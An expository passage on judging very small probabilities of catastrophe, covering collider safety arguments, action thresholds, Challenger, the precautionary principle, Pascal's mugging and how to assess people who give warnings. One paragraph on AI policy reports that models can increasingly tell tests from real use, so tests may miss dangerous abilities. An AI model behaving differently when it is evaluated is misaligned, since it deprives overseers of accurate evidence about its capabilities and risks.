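That last calculation comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. They ask what someone should believe after reading a careful report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If X stands for the catastrophe and A for the argument being sound, then

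P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

where P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the chance if it isn't. Suppose the argument has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk in that case is one in 10,000. The first term is just under one in a billion. The second is 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million. The reader should therefore put the chance at about one in ten million, a hundred times more than the report does. With one in 1,000 for both unknowns, as in Ord and colleagues' own example, the answer is one in a million.

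Nearly all of the risk now comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the scientists refined their calculation until it gave one in a trillion, the total risk would hardly change, but an outside check that halved the chance of a flaw would nearly halve it. The correction matters much less for ordinary risks. An estimate of 10 per cent would stay very close to 10 per cent after allowing for a small chance of error.

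Estimates of how often such arguments are flawed also depend on the comparison class. Journals retract about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but Ord and colleagues cite a model suggesting that the figure would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors, and audits of working spreadsheets have found mistakes in about 88 per cent of them. In the example above, using the raw retraction rate would give a total risk of about 7 in a billion, and using the 11 per cent error rate would give about 11 in a million. The higher rates are surely too high, because most rounding errors don't overturn a conclusion, but the retraction rate is too low, because many flawed papers are never retracted.

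Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, of modelling and of calculation. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats it from within. Any model based on the physics of his day would have had the same fault, so comparing such models would not have revealed it. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 knew the relevant theory and, given the stakes, had every reason to be careful, but they left one reaction out of their model. They expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

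The weakest part of the formula is P(X|not A), because a flaw in a proof of safety doesn't make anything dangerous. The term is the chance of disaster a reader would estimate without the proof. For example, Jaffe and colleagues noted that the assumptions that defeat the lunar evidence would not make strangelets easier to produce. Their theory would still imply that RHIC was safe. Ord and colleagues would answer that the theory might be flawed too, and that nobody has much idea what the risk would be then. Both points are fair, so the best remedy is a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. Two independent arguments that each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing will both fail only once in a million. If they share an assumption, so that the second fails one time in ten when the first does, both will fail once in 10,000.

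Some critics feared that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own approach, and conclude that even if it has a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, a reader should raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

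### Kent's criticism of the collider reports

Dar and colleagues concluded from their limit of 2 in a billion per year that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Kent pointed out that this is a mistake, because a risk at that limit gives one expected disaster over that period, which means a 63 per cent chance of at least one. The first version of the Brookhaven report made a similar mistake when it described a limit of about one in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

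Kent later guessed that the physicists had treated evidence against a large risk as if it also ruled out a small one. If RHIC were almost certain to destroy the Earth, the Moon would have received at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets by now, and its chance of surviving them all would be practically zero, so its survival is excellent evidence against near-certain disaster. But if RHIC had a one in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth, the Moon would have received about one dangerous strangelet and might easily have survived.

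Kent also multiplied the limits by the six billion people then alive. Dar and colleagues' limit for ten years of running was 2 in 100 million, which allows an average of 120 deaths, and the weakest of Brookhaven's revised lunar limits allows 60,000. Alvaro De Rújula, one of the CERN theorists, told *New Scientist* that this multiplication was "absurd". Kent replied that a laboratory would never get permission for an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people.

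In their second version, the Brookhaven physicists removed the reassuring phrases, declined to say what level of risk would be acceptable, and rested their case on theory. By one estimate in their report, the chance of producing a typical dangerous strangelet during RHIC's lifetime was about 2 in 10³⁵, even if such strangelets exist. They added that no limit on the risk is possible for someone willing to assume arbitrarily bad physics. Kent accepted that the theoretical case might be defensible, but said the laboratory had publicised a different one. In April 2003 the laboratory's website still directed readers to the first version. Kent never claimed that RHIC was dangerous, and thought the real risk was probably small or zero, but he correctly argued that the evidence from nature showed less than the physicists had said.

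### Black holes at CERN

The argument about black holes changed more often. In 1999 the Brookhaven committee wrote that no accelerator in the foreseeable future could make one. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) notes that advances in string theory later undermined the assumptions behind this. By 2001 physicists were suggesting that CERN's planned Large Hadron Collider (LHC) might make a black hole every second if space has hidden extra dimensions. A 2003 CERN study concluded that these black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, an effect that most physicists accept but nobody has observed. A year later William Unruh, a leading expert on the effect, co-wrote a paper calling it an open question whether real black holes emit the radiation.

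CERN then turned to cosmic rays. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of the collisions in about 100,000 LHC programmes. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might pass straight through the planet, while one made by the LHC might stay. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore looked for stars dense enough to stop a black hole made by a cosmic ray, and found eight such white dwarfs that were still intact.

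Johnson sees a pattern in which physicists offered each argument with complete confidence, then quietly replaced it when somebody found a weakness. He also shows how the claims became more certain as the work moved up through CERN. Giddings and Mangano found no risk "of any significance", the safety review found "no conceivable danger", and a committee above it called the result proof. Ord and colleagues judge the same work more favourably. They think it combines three arguments, each covering cases where the previous one fails, and that this makes it much stronger than any of them alone. But they did not think it settled the question. If there were a one in 10,000 chance that the combined argument was flawed, the risk of disaster in that case would have to be below 0.15 per cent to keep the expected deaths under 1,000, and they knew of no good argument that it was.

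Warnings can be wrong for the same reasons as reassurances. In *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008), the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga argued that a black hole at the LHC might release energy like a nuclear bomb. Giddings and Mangano replied within three weeks, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), that he had used a formula where it didn't apply. The correct output was about a tenth of a microwatt, so his figure was too high by a factor of 10²³. Plaga denied the mistake. According to Johnson, he had also argued that unusually small black holes might pass through white dwarfs, which the reply did not mention.

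In 2008 John Ellis of CERN told colleagues that the way to end the argument was to get the LHC working. Running it was a poor test of the danger, because by Giddings and Mangano's own calculations a black hole could take 300,000 years or more to consume the Earth. *The many lives of RHIC* (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026) describes a quarter century of discovery at that collider. Taken alone, 25 years without a disaster rule out only yearly risks above about 11 per cent, and a fast disaster would have left nobody to observe it.

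### What forecasters can do with very small numbers

People sometimes state very small probabilities without calculating them. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have stopped the first atomic bomb test if the chance of igniting the atmosphere had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The scientists who studied the question had not calculated any such figure. Hans Bethe, who had worked on it, told Kent he thought Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head", and that it was far too large. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano spoke at an Oxford conference of much smaller probabilities, below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human argument is reliable enough to support.

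A forecaster's track record can't settle such cases either. Imagine that one forecaster gives a chance of one in 1,000 to each of 1,000 unrelated disasters, another gives each a chance of one in 10,000, and none of them happens. The chance of seeing no disasters is 37 per cent if the first forecaster is right and 90 per cent if the second is, so the result favours the second by only about 2.5 to 1. Ruling out the first forecaster's figure at the 95 per cent level would take about 3,000 such questions without a disaster. Good calibration on questions with a 10 or 20 per cent chance shows general skill, but it is weak evidence that someone can tell one in 1,000 from one in a million.

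People can estimate tiny probabilities accurately when they understand the mechanism or can check their estimates against more common events. Lottery companies, for example, rely on odds of less than one in a million and stay in business. Ord and colleagues suggest checking whether an estimate for a large disaster also predicts the right number of small ones. This is possible for asteroids because small ones strike far more often than large ones. Even so, estimates differ. Kent gives about one in 100 million per year for an asteroid ten kilometres across, while Ord and colleagues cite about one in a billion for a large impact.

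For most new dangers there is no such check. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses AI alongside the space shuttle Challenger, argues that when a choice can't be put off, people have to work with experts' imprecise and disputed estimates, because doing nothing is also a choice. It adds that worries about absurdly small probabilities don't apply to AI, where the estimates of disaster are far from tiny. The main uncertainty about AI is in the experts' judgement, and Ord and colleagues' formula changes an estimate of several per cent much less than an estimate of one in a billion.

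## How likely a disaster must be before acting is worth it

Whether a one in 1,000 chance of disaster justifies a precaution depends on what the precaution costs, how much harm it would prevent and how bad the disaster would be. Those figures determine the action threshold, the lowest probability of disaster at which the precaution is worth its cost.

### The action threshold

Suppose a town can strengthen its dam at a cost C. The chance that the dam would otherwise fail is p, and a failure would cost the town L. Strengthening it would avert a share e of that loss, where e is 1 for complete protection and 0 for useless work. If the town does nothing, its expected loss is pL. If it does the work, it pays C for certain and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L. The work is cheaper on average when

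C + p(1 − e)L < pL

which simplifies to

p > C/(eL)

If the work costs $1 million, a failure costs $1 billion and e is 0.5, the threshold is $1 million divided by $500 million, or 0.2 per cent. Suppose 500 towns each face exactly this risk and all do the work, spending $500 million in total. On average, one dam would have failed without the work, and the work saves half of the $1 billion loss, so the towns break even as a group. The other 499 towns each spent $1 million on a dam that would not have failed. There is also a 37 per cent chance that none of the 500 dams would have failed, in which case a sound policy would have produced 500 false alarms and no successes.

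Natural selection seems to have produced similar behaviour. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) describes an animal that uses 100 calories to run from a noise and would lose 10,000 if a lion attacked. It should run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1 per cent. Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of the times it runs will be false alarms, but this is true only of noises at the threshold. If the noises it runs from have an average 5 per cent chance of being a lion, 95 per cent of them will be false alarms. Nesse uses the principle to explain why panic attacks, fever and vomiting often seem excessive.

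The rule comes from weather forecasting. *Predictability and economic value* traces the model to a 1922 paper by Ångström. Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2021), in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*, credit Thompson with introducing the threshold in 1952 and Murphy with extending it in 1976 to precautions that prevent only part of the loss. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add to the model the chance that people obey a warning. If only half obey, the warning costs half as much and saves half as much, so the threshold stays the same unless false alarms make people less willing to obey later warnings.

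Howard and colleagues asked nearly 500 firms in and around Dallas and Fort Worth how they would respond to a tornado warning. 80 per cent said they would take costly steps, such as suspending work, after an ordinary warning that gave no probability. About 70 per cent of such warnings are false alarms, so the chance of a tornado after one is around 30 per cent. But only 19 per cent of firms said they would take those steps if the warning stated a 25 per cent chance.

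They estimate that warnings with probabilities would save American firms $2.3 to $7.6 billion a year, mostly because firms would stop work less often. But they inferred how much firms stood to lose by assuming that firms already follow the threshold rule, rather than by asking them, and they counted only property. A 25 per cent chance of a tornado within 7.5 kilometres means only about a 0.4 per cent chance that it hits a particular building. Stopping work costs about $13,000 on average, so at those odds it is worthwhile only if it would prevent a loss of more than $3.5 million. Few small firms could move that much property out of the way in time, but the lives of their staff could easily be worth more.

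The rule doesn't require an exact probability. If the threshold is 0.2 per cent, a town that can't tell whether the risk is 1 or 10 per cent should act either way. If half of its equally trustworthy engineers say 1 per cent and the other half 0.01 per cent, the average is about 0.5 per cent, so the town should still act. A town that could never recover from losing $1 billion should use a somewhat lower threshold than the formula gives, as people pay more to insure a house than they expect to claim.

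### "Big bang, low bar"

The larger the possible loss, the less likely it has to be before acting is worth it. The philosopher Huw Price proposes the title of his paper *Big Bang, Low Bar* as a slogan for this principle. He wants a reminder as handy as "correlation is not causation", which scientists and journalists all know, for anyone about to dismiss a danger because it is unlikely.

One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Seals in its booster rockets had failed because of the cold. Engineers at Thiokol, the company that supplied the seals, had predicted such a catastrophe six months earlier, and they spent hours arguing for a delay the day before the launch. Their managers agreed at first. Then one NASA official said he was "appalled" by the recommendation, and another, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether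 Thiokol wanted him to launch "next April". The managers overruled the engineers. The engineers were only asking for a delay that night, though Mulloy's objection about cost would have been reasonable if their worry had meant grounding the shuttle all winter.

NASA's management said it aimed for a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure for the space shuttle. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed for the official inquiry estimated the chance at about one in 100. NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost the shuttle on two of them.

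Price concludes that the two sides of such an argument need different amounts of proof. In the first dam example, people who want to strengthen the dam only have to show a 0.2 per cent chance of failure, while those who want to leave it alone have to be more than 99.8 per cent sure that it will hold. In 2023 an editorial in the journal *Nature* dismissed talk of human extinction through AI as "fearmongering narratives". Price objects that *Nature* couldn't have had the expertise to rule out the danger with the certainty needed for a loss that large, given that leading researchers in the field were worried. He doesn't argue that the danger is real.

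Price suggests the accident rate of commercial flights, about one in 10 million, as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. This treats the whole human population like the passengers on one plane. It leaves out the people who would never be born, and counting them would lower the limit. Like the slogan, it also leaves out the cost of acting. If stopping AI research delayed cures for common diseases, C would be enormous and the threshold for stopping would rise with it. The slogan is most useful for deciding whether to investigate a danger, because investigating usually costs little.

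### Who should set the standard of proof

Hospitals and courts already adjust their standards to how bad each kind of mistake is. Emergency doctors examine many people with indigestion to avoid sending home one who is having a heart attack. A criminal court would rather free some guilty people than jail an innocent one. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the court should convict only when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

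Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists should do the same. Inductive risk, a term she takes from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Her main example is research on whether dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, cause cancer in laboratory animals. Suppose a chemical doubles the share of rats that develop tumours from 20 to 40 per cent, and a laboratory compares 50 dosed rats with 50 others. If the researchers accept a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, they will miss the effect about 30 per cent of the time. If they accept only a 1 per cent chance, they will miss it more than half the time. They can reduce both errors only with a better experiment, such as one with more rats. Otherwise, reducing the risk of needless regulation increases the risk to people's health.

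Douglas accepts Hempel's view that values affect only how much evidence is enough to accept a hypothesis, not whether a piece of evidence supports it. She doesn't want scientists to believe something because it would be convenient.

The philosophers Richard Jeffrey and Ernan McMullin thought that people other than scientists should weigh the consequences. Jeffrey held that a scientist should report a probability and let others decide how to act. This helps when people have different thresholds for acting. A 5 per cent chance of flooding may be enough for a hospital to move its patients but not for a farmer to move his hay, and a forecaster who only said "flood" or "no flood" would mislead one of them.

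Douglas replies that people treat what scientists say as authoritative, so scientists share responsibility for the damage if they are wrong. She adds that scientists take risks long before they report a result, when they decide which method to trust and which data to count. Officials never see most of those decisions. For example, deciding whether an ambiguous spot on a slide is a tumour affects the probability in the final report. Scientists can also withhold or defer judgement, as *Inductive Risk* discusses, but that is little help to an official who has to decide by Monday whether to close the schools.

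Jeffrey's division of labour still seems the better default for rare disasters, provided that scientists also disclose the choices behind their number. Otherwise, a scientist may raise an estimate from 1 to 5 per cent to be on the safe side, and an official may then apply a low threshold for the same reason, so the decision corrects for the same danger twice.

### "Probably not" in early 2020

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thinks that many people in early 2020 never compared the probability of a disaster with a threshold for acting. He argues in Slate Star Codex's *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* that the pandemic was hard to predict. On 20 February the superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had selected for their record of accurate predictions, gave only a 3 per cent chance that there would be more than 200,000 cases a month later, but the number did exceed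 200,000. Alexander thinks that journalists and officials made a worse mistake by concluding from "probably not a disaster" that nobody needed to do anything.

Alexander had seen something similar in a survey of a forum about probabilistic reasoning. Many of its regular users had signed up for cryonics, which means having their brains frozen after death in the hope of being revived later. They put the chance of success at 12 per cent on average, while a comparison group with no interest in cryonics said 15 per cent. Alexander thinks the comparison group treated 15 per cent as a no, while the regulars thought a 12 per cent chance of eternal life was worth paying for. The survey doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that the regulars cared more about living forever or had more money to spend on it.

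Alexander wanted journalists to ask experts how confident they were. He argues that a 10 per cent chance of a pandemic that would kill hundreds of thousands of people should have been the headline, and that a 10 or 20 per cent chance of averting one would have justified quarantine and social distancing. But he doesn't estimate what those measures would cost, and whether they were worth taking depends on that. The following invented figures are for a country that would lose $1 trillion in a pandemic.

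| Measure | Cost | Share of the loss averted | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy extra tests and masks | $1 billion | 5% | 2% |
| Quarantine travellers | $10 billion | 10% | 10% |
| Close schools and ban large gatherings | $60 billion | 30% | 20% |

On these figures a 3 per cent chance would have justified the tests and masks but not the closures. The superforecasters' 3 per cent also covered only cases within one month, and the chance of a disaster later in the year must have been higher. The threshold for a household to stock up was lower still, because people can eat the food later.

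Alexander praises the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on 6 February 2020 that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but possible, and advised people to buy supplies. He also praises the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who urged people to prepare that month and had given a similar warning about Ebola in 2014. The CDC had said there could be a million Ebola cases, but there were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this against Tufekci, because she had said only that it might be very bad and that people should prepare. This is fair, but a person who only ever says "might" can never be wrong. Acting on every 10 per cent risk also means raising a false alarm nine times out of ten, as the United States did in 1976 when it vaccinated people against a swine flu epidemic that never came.

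### Precautions that do harm

The precautions discussed so far mostly cause expense and trouble, but some precautions kill people. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) makes this his main objection to the principle, a rule in many treaties that governments should guard against harm before they have proof of it.

The principle has weak and strong versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". Sunstein thinks no reasonable person could object to that. He recommends matching the response to the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm leads to more research, stronger evidence to public disclosure, and still stronger evidence to regulation. The table above does something similar with probabilities. The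 Wingspread Declaration, which a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials issued in 1998, goes further. It calls for precautions against any threat to health or the environment and puts the burden of proof on those who propose an activity.

Sunstein argues that a strong version of the precautionary principle forbids everything. Banning a pesticide may lead farmers to use a worse one, and closing a nuclear plant may mean burning more coal, so the principle would prohibit both the activity and the ban. He thinks it seems to give guidance only because people ignore some of the risks. For example, they notice losses more than missed benefits and assume that nature is harmless. Governments are also cautious about some risks and not others. When he wrote, Europe was more cautious than the United States about hormones in beef, while the United States was more cautious about mad cow disease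 in beef and donated blood.

One advantage of putting the burden of proof on a company, as the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener has pointed out, is that the company is usually best placed to produce the missing information. *Cost-Benefit Analysis Versus the Precautionary Principle*, a review of Sunstein's later book *Laws of Fear*, accepts much of his criticism but finds that his own proposals don't solve the problems of cost-benefit analysis.

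Japan's response to the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident shows how large the hidden harms of precaution can be, and how hard they are to compare. Within 14 months Japan had stopped all nuclear power production. It imported more fossil fuel, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. People used less electricity, especially in winter, and more died in very cold weather. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, estimated at least 1,280 extra deaths by the end of 2014 in 21 cities with 28 per cent of the population. They compared this with 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and a projected 130 from radiation, and concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident.

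The figure for the 21 cities is slightly lower than the total for the accident, so the conclusion depends on extending it to the whole country, which would give about 4,600 deaths. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), the journal version, still reports the deaths in cold weather in its abstract but no longer compares them there with the accident. That was the wrong comparison, because the shutdown could only prevent the next accident. If the shutdown caused 4,600 deaths in four years, and the next accident would have killed 100,000 people, the shutdown would have saved lives on balance only if the chance of that accident in those four years was above 4.6 per cent.

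### What waiting is worth

The formula compares acting now with never acting, but people can often wait and find out more. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the town's dam has a fault that will eventually destroy it, at a loss of $1 billion. A complete repair costs $40 million, so the threshold is 4 per cent, and repairing the dam is better than never repairing it. However, engineers are already doing a survey that will show in a year whether the fault exists.

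| Plan | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Never repair | $50 million |
| Repair now | $40 million |
| Wait for the survey, if the dam can't fail before then | $2 million |
| Wait, if a faulty dam has a 50% chance of failing before then | $26 million |
| Wait, if a faulty dam has a 90% chance of failing before then | $45 million |
| Install supports now, and sell them for $35 million if there is no fault | $7 million |

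Waiting costs so little in the third row because the town pays for the repair only if the dam needs it, which happens 5 per cent of the time. An immediate repair would be the better choice only if a faulty dam had at least about an 80 per cent chance of failing within the year. But if the town can use supports that it can sell afterwards, acting now is better once that chance exceeds 10 per cent. A precaution that people can undo is therefore worth taking at a much lower risk of disaster than a permanent one.

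Waiting helps only if new information arrives in time to act on it. If nobody were surveying the dam, the town would know no more after a year than before. In Joplin, people who waited to see the tornado got better information but had little time left to use it. If cases in an epidemic double every three days, officials who wait two weeks for better data will face about 25 times as many cases.

Governments now face this kind of choice with AI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls it the "evidence dilemma". The report drew on more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. It says that AI systems improve quickly while evidence about the risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Acting too early may entrench measures that are ineffective or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave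 people exposed. The report makes no policy recommendations. It covers evidence published before December 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since then, which makes waiting for conclusive evidence harder to defend.

The report's finding that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use weakens the case for waiting, because tests may fail to reveal a dangerous ability. The report also found that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. A company can remove such safeguards later if they prove unnecessary, but it can't recall a model once it has published the weights, the numbers needed to run it. Postponing publication for a year means losing a year of benefits, but the company can still publish afterward.

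Neither finding settles how strict the rules should be. Laws can be hard to repeal, so governments can't assume that all regulation will be temporary and impose little burden. Bengio and colleagues themselves warn about entrenchment.

### Tiny chances of vast harm

If the threshold keeps falling as the possible loss grows, a large enough threat seems to justify any precaution, however unlikely the threat. Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. A stranger threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people unless you hand over five dollars. If you put the chance that this is true at one in 10²⁰, and the stranger threatens 10³⁰ people, the expected number of deaths is ten billion, so under the formula you should pay. If you refuse, the stranger can name a larger number.

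Philosophers and economists have suggested several ways out, and each has a weakness.

- The economist Robin Hanson argued that the larger the number of people, the less likely it is that one stranger controls the fate of them all. If the probability falls as fast as the number rises, naming a larger number gains the stranger nothing. It is hard to show that the probability always falls fast enough.
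- Others put an upper limit on how bad any outcome can be. Beyond that limit, however, another billion deaths would count for almost nothing.
- A third group ignores any chance below some cut-off, such as one in a billion. But a one in 1,000 danger could consist of two million separate dangers that each fall below the cut-off, and ignoring them one by one would mean ignoring the whole.
- As with the dropped pencil, the risks of paying and of refusing might cancel out. This works only when there is no evidence either way.

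Price's own, more practical reply is that people have to rely on the expertise of whoever raises the concern. The Thiokol engineers had designed the part they expected to fail, whereas the mugger offers no evidence.

None of these replies gives a reason to ignore a 5 per cent risk. It is far above any plausible cut-off, and the possible loss doesn't have to be astronomical to justify a precaution. If the loss would be $1 billion, an effective precaution is worth up to $50 million. A 5 per cent chance of killing all eight billion people alive means 400 million expected deaths, or four million if the estimate is 100 times too high. On average, one in twenty unrelated risks of 5 per cent will come true, whereas someone could give in to a new mugger every day for a lifetime and almost certainly never prevent anything.

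Even when a disaster is fairly likely, one person working to prevent it may have only a tiny chance of making a difference. If a researcher's career lowers a 5 per cent risk of extinction by one in a billion, it saves eight lives on average but will almost certainly change nothing. Voters are in a similar position, since one vote hardly ever decides an election. A government or a large company has a better chance of making a difference, because it may be able to lower the risk by a percentage point.

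## Deciding whether to believe the person who warns

Town councillors can't inspect a dam themselves, so to compare its risk with their threshold for action, they have to judge the engineer who warns them. Suppose one dam in 100 is faulty, and the engineer raises the alarm about 90 per cent of faulty dams and 5 per cent of sound ones. For every 10,000 dams he inspects, he will flag 90 faulty dams and 495 sound ones, so a dam he flags has about a 15 per cent chance of being faulty. If he raised the alarm about half of all sound dams, that chance would be less than 2 per cent.

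Listeners seldom know how often a person warns when nothing is wrong. They remember an expert who foresaw a disaster but soon forget those who predicted disasters that never came.

### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandras

Richard Clarke, a former head of counter-terrorism at the White House, and R. P. Eddy propose a way to judge warnings in their book *Warnings* (2017). They call an expert whose accurate warning goes unheeded a Cassandra, after the prophet in Greek myth. One of their cases is Ivor van Heerden, a storm-surge modeller at Louisiana State University who concluded that New Orleans's levees could not withstand a hurricane as strong as Katrina. Another is a Boston accountant who warned that Bernard Madoff's investment fund would collapse.

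Clarke summarised the book in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*. He believes the cases have enough in common for people to tell in advance whether someone giving a warning is likely to be right or is spreading baseless fear. He and Eddy assess each warning under four headings and call the result the Cassandra Coefficient.

| Heading | Features they look for |
|---|---|
| The warner | Proven expertise, arguments from data, a habit of questioning accepted views, a sense of personal responsibility, often an anxious or abrasive manner |
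| The critics | Little expertise of their own, a career or money tied to the accepted view, a wish to put the decision off |
| The decision maker | A full agenda, an ideology that rules out the remedy, too little technical knowledge, unclear responsibility |
| The issue | No precedent, or a danger so large or strange that people can't picture it |

Clarke told Big Think, an online magazine, that the four headings came from asking why a warning had failed. Most of the features help to explain that, but they are little help in judging whether the warning was correct. An abrasive manner makes people less willing to listen to a hurricane expert, but it has no effect on whether the levees will hold. A lack of precedent can also lead people to dismiss a warning, but imaginary disasters lack precedent too. The features that help in judging whether a warning is correct are the warner's expertise,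 the data, and whether the critics have an answer to the data.

Clarke and Eddy also worked out their list from warnings that had come true, which can show how many correct warners had a feature but not how many mistaken ones did. Suppose that 20 warners turn out to be right and 1,000 wrong, and 18 of the 20 argue from data. If 300 of the mistaken warners also argue from data, a warner who does has about a 6 per cent chance of being right, compared with 2 per cent for warners in general. If 900 of them do, the chance is also about 2 per cent, so the feature is useless. A reader of Clarke's article similarly objected that he could start a blog for every major city in the world, predict an economic crash on each, and be right in a few cities without deserving anyone's attention.

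A fair test would score every serious warning made in a given year, before anyone knew the outcomes, and then wait to see which were right. Clarke and Eddy applied their method to future dangers, including AI, gene editing and asteroids, but for disasters this rare the wait could be very long.

The climate scientist James Hansen, one of their Cassandras, told Congress in 1988 that human activity was changing the climate, and he was right. He now predicts that the sea will rise much faster than the UN's climate panel expects, possibly by several metres in as little as 50 years. His record is a good reason to hear him out, but it is only partial evidence for the new claim, because he was right about whether the world would warm and the new claim is about how fast ice will melt.

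### What the Challenger engineers knew

The engineers who tried to stop the launch of Challenger were unusually easy to identify as experts. *Big Bang, Low Bar* points out that Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues at Thiokol had designed the part they were worried about. The part was a rubber seal called an O-ring, which kept hot gas from escaping through the joints of the booster rockets. Six months before the launch, Boisjoly had warned managers in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order" that would include "loss of human life".

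The day before the launch, the forecast was for temperatures below freezing. No shuttle had flown with its seals colder than 53°F (12°C), and Thiokol first recommended waiting until it was at least that warm. Thiokol's managers dropped the recommendation under pressure from NASA. Boisjoly and a colleague later told National Public Radio that the managers had "put their management hats on". The two men were not neutral witnesses to the argument, but nobody disputes that the managers dropped the recommendation.

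The engineers had better evidence than they presented. People on the call compared only the flights on which heat had damaged the seals, and among those flights temperature seemed to make little difference. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also looked at the flights without damage. Seals had been damaged on all four of the coldest flights, but on only three of the roughly 20 warmer ones. Like Clarke and Eddy, the people on the call had made the mistake of studying only the cases where something went wrong.

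As rules of thumb, Price suggests that listeners should listen to experts, as far as they can identify them, and expect to hear unwelcome things from them. If they start to think badly of a messenger because they dislike the message, they should take that as a danger sign. They should also remember that other people with something at stake have reasons to disparage the messenger.

A NASA official who knew nothing about rubber could have applied these rules. Thiokol's engineers had raised the problem months earlier, so their warning wasn't just last-minute nerves. NASA was their company's customer, so they had nothing to gain by annoying it. The officials who objected to the warning had no evidence that the seals would work in freezing weather. It would also have helped to know how often the engineers had opposed launches that went well, because an objection from someone who objects every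 time gives no information about a particular launch.

The shuttle's flight record also helps to choose between the managers' figure of one in 100,000 for a catastrophic failure and the engineers' one in 100. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for about 270 years and expected to lose one. The 24 safe missions before the Challenger accident gave that figure little support, because even at one in 100 the shuttle had a 79 per cent chance of surviving them all. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in the first 25 missions was 22 per cent on the engineers' figure and 0.025 per cent on the managers', so the accident alone favoured the engineers' figure by almost 900 to one.

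### Cold fusion and the reputation trap

NASA held a meeting to hear the engineers, but other warnings never get one because respectable people don't want to be seen taking the subject seriously. Price calls this a reputation trap, in which a subject is so discredited that anyone who examines it with an open mind is discredited too. He became interested in such subjects partly because he co-founded a research centre at Cambridge on risks to human survival, some of which he said had a reputation for being "a bit flakey".

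Price (2022), in *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, uses cold fusion as his main example. In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that a tabletop experiment with palladium and a heavy form of hydrogen gave off more heat than any chemical reaction could explain. They concluded that atomic nuclei were fusing at around room temperature, although fusion normally requires temperatures like those inside the Sun. Many laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and most physicists gave up on it. Although cold fusion would be a benefit rather than a danger, Price thinks the same reasoning applies, because wrongly dismissing it could deprive the world of a source of clean energy.

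Price argues that people's reasons for ignoring newer cold fusion results are circular. They ignore the results because cold fusion is pseudoscience, and they believe it is pseudoscience because other laboratories failed to reproduce the original experiment decades ago. Nobody who reasons this way could learn that a later experiment had succeeded. The chief scientist of a US Navy laboratory recalled that colleagues considered the subject "a career ender". As an example of mistaken ridicule, Price cites the Australian researchers Barry Marshall and Robin Warren, who discovered that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers and won a Nobel Prize after years of scorn. If they had discovered a new route to a pandemic, the delay in taking them seriously might have killed millions.

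Price became interested in cold fusion in 2011, when Andrea Rossi, an engineer from Bologna, claimed to have a reactor that produced useful amounts of heat. That year a team of respected physicists also reported that particles called neutrinos had travelled faster than light. A physicist friend thought the neutrino claim was more likely to be true because of who had made it. Price thought Rossi's was more likely because it broke no basic law of physics, and they bet a dinner on it. The neutrino result turned out to be caused by a loose optical cable, so the team's good reputation was not a reliable guide.

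Swedish and Italian physicists then tested Rossi's device for up to a month and reported more heat than chemistry could explain. Rossi also got an American patent. In an essay in December 2015, Price wrote that fraud or a large measurement error was still possible but seemed to be becoming less likely. He expected cold fusion to become mainstream science soon.

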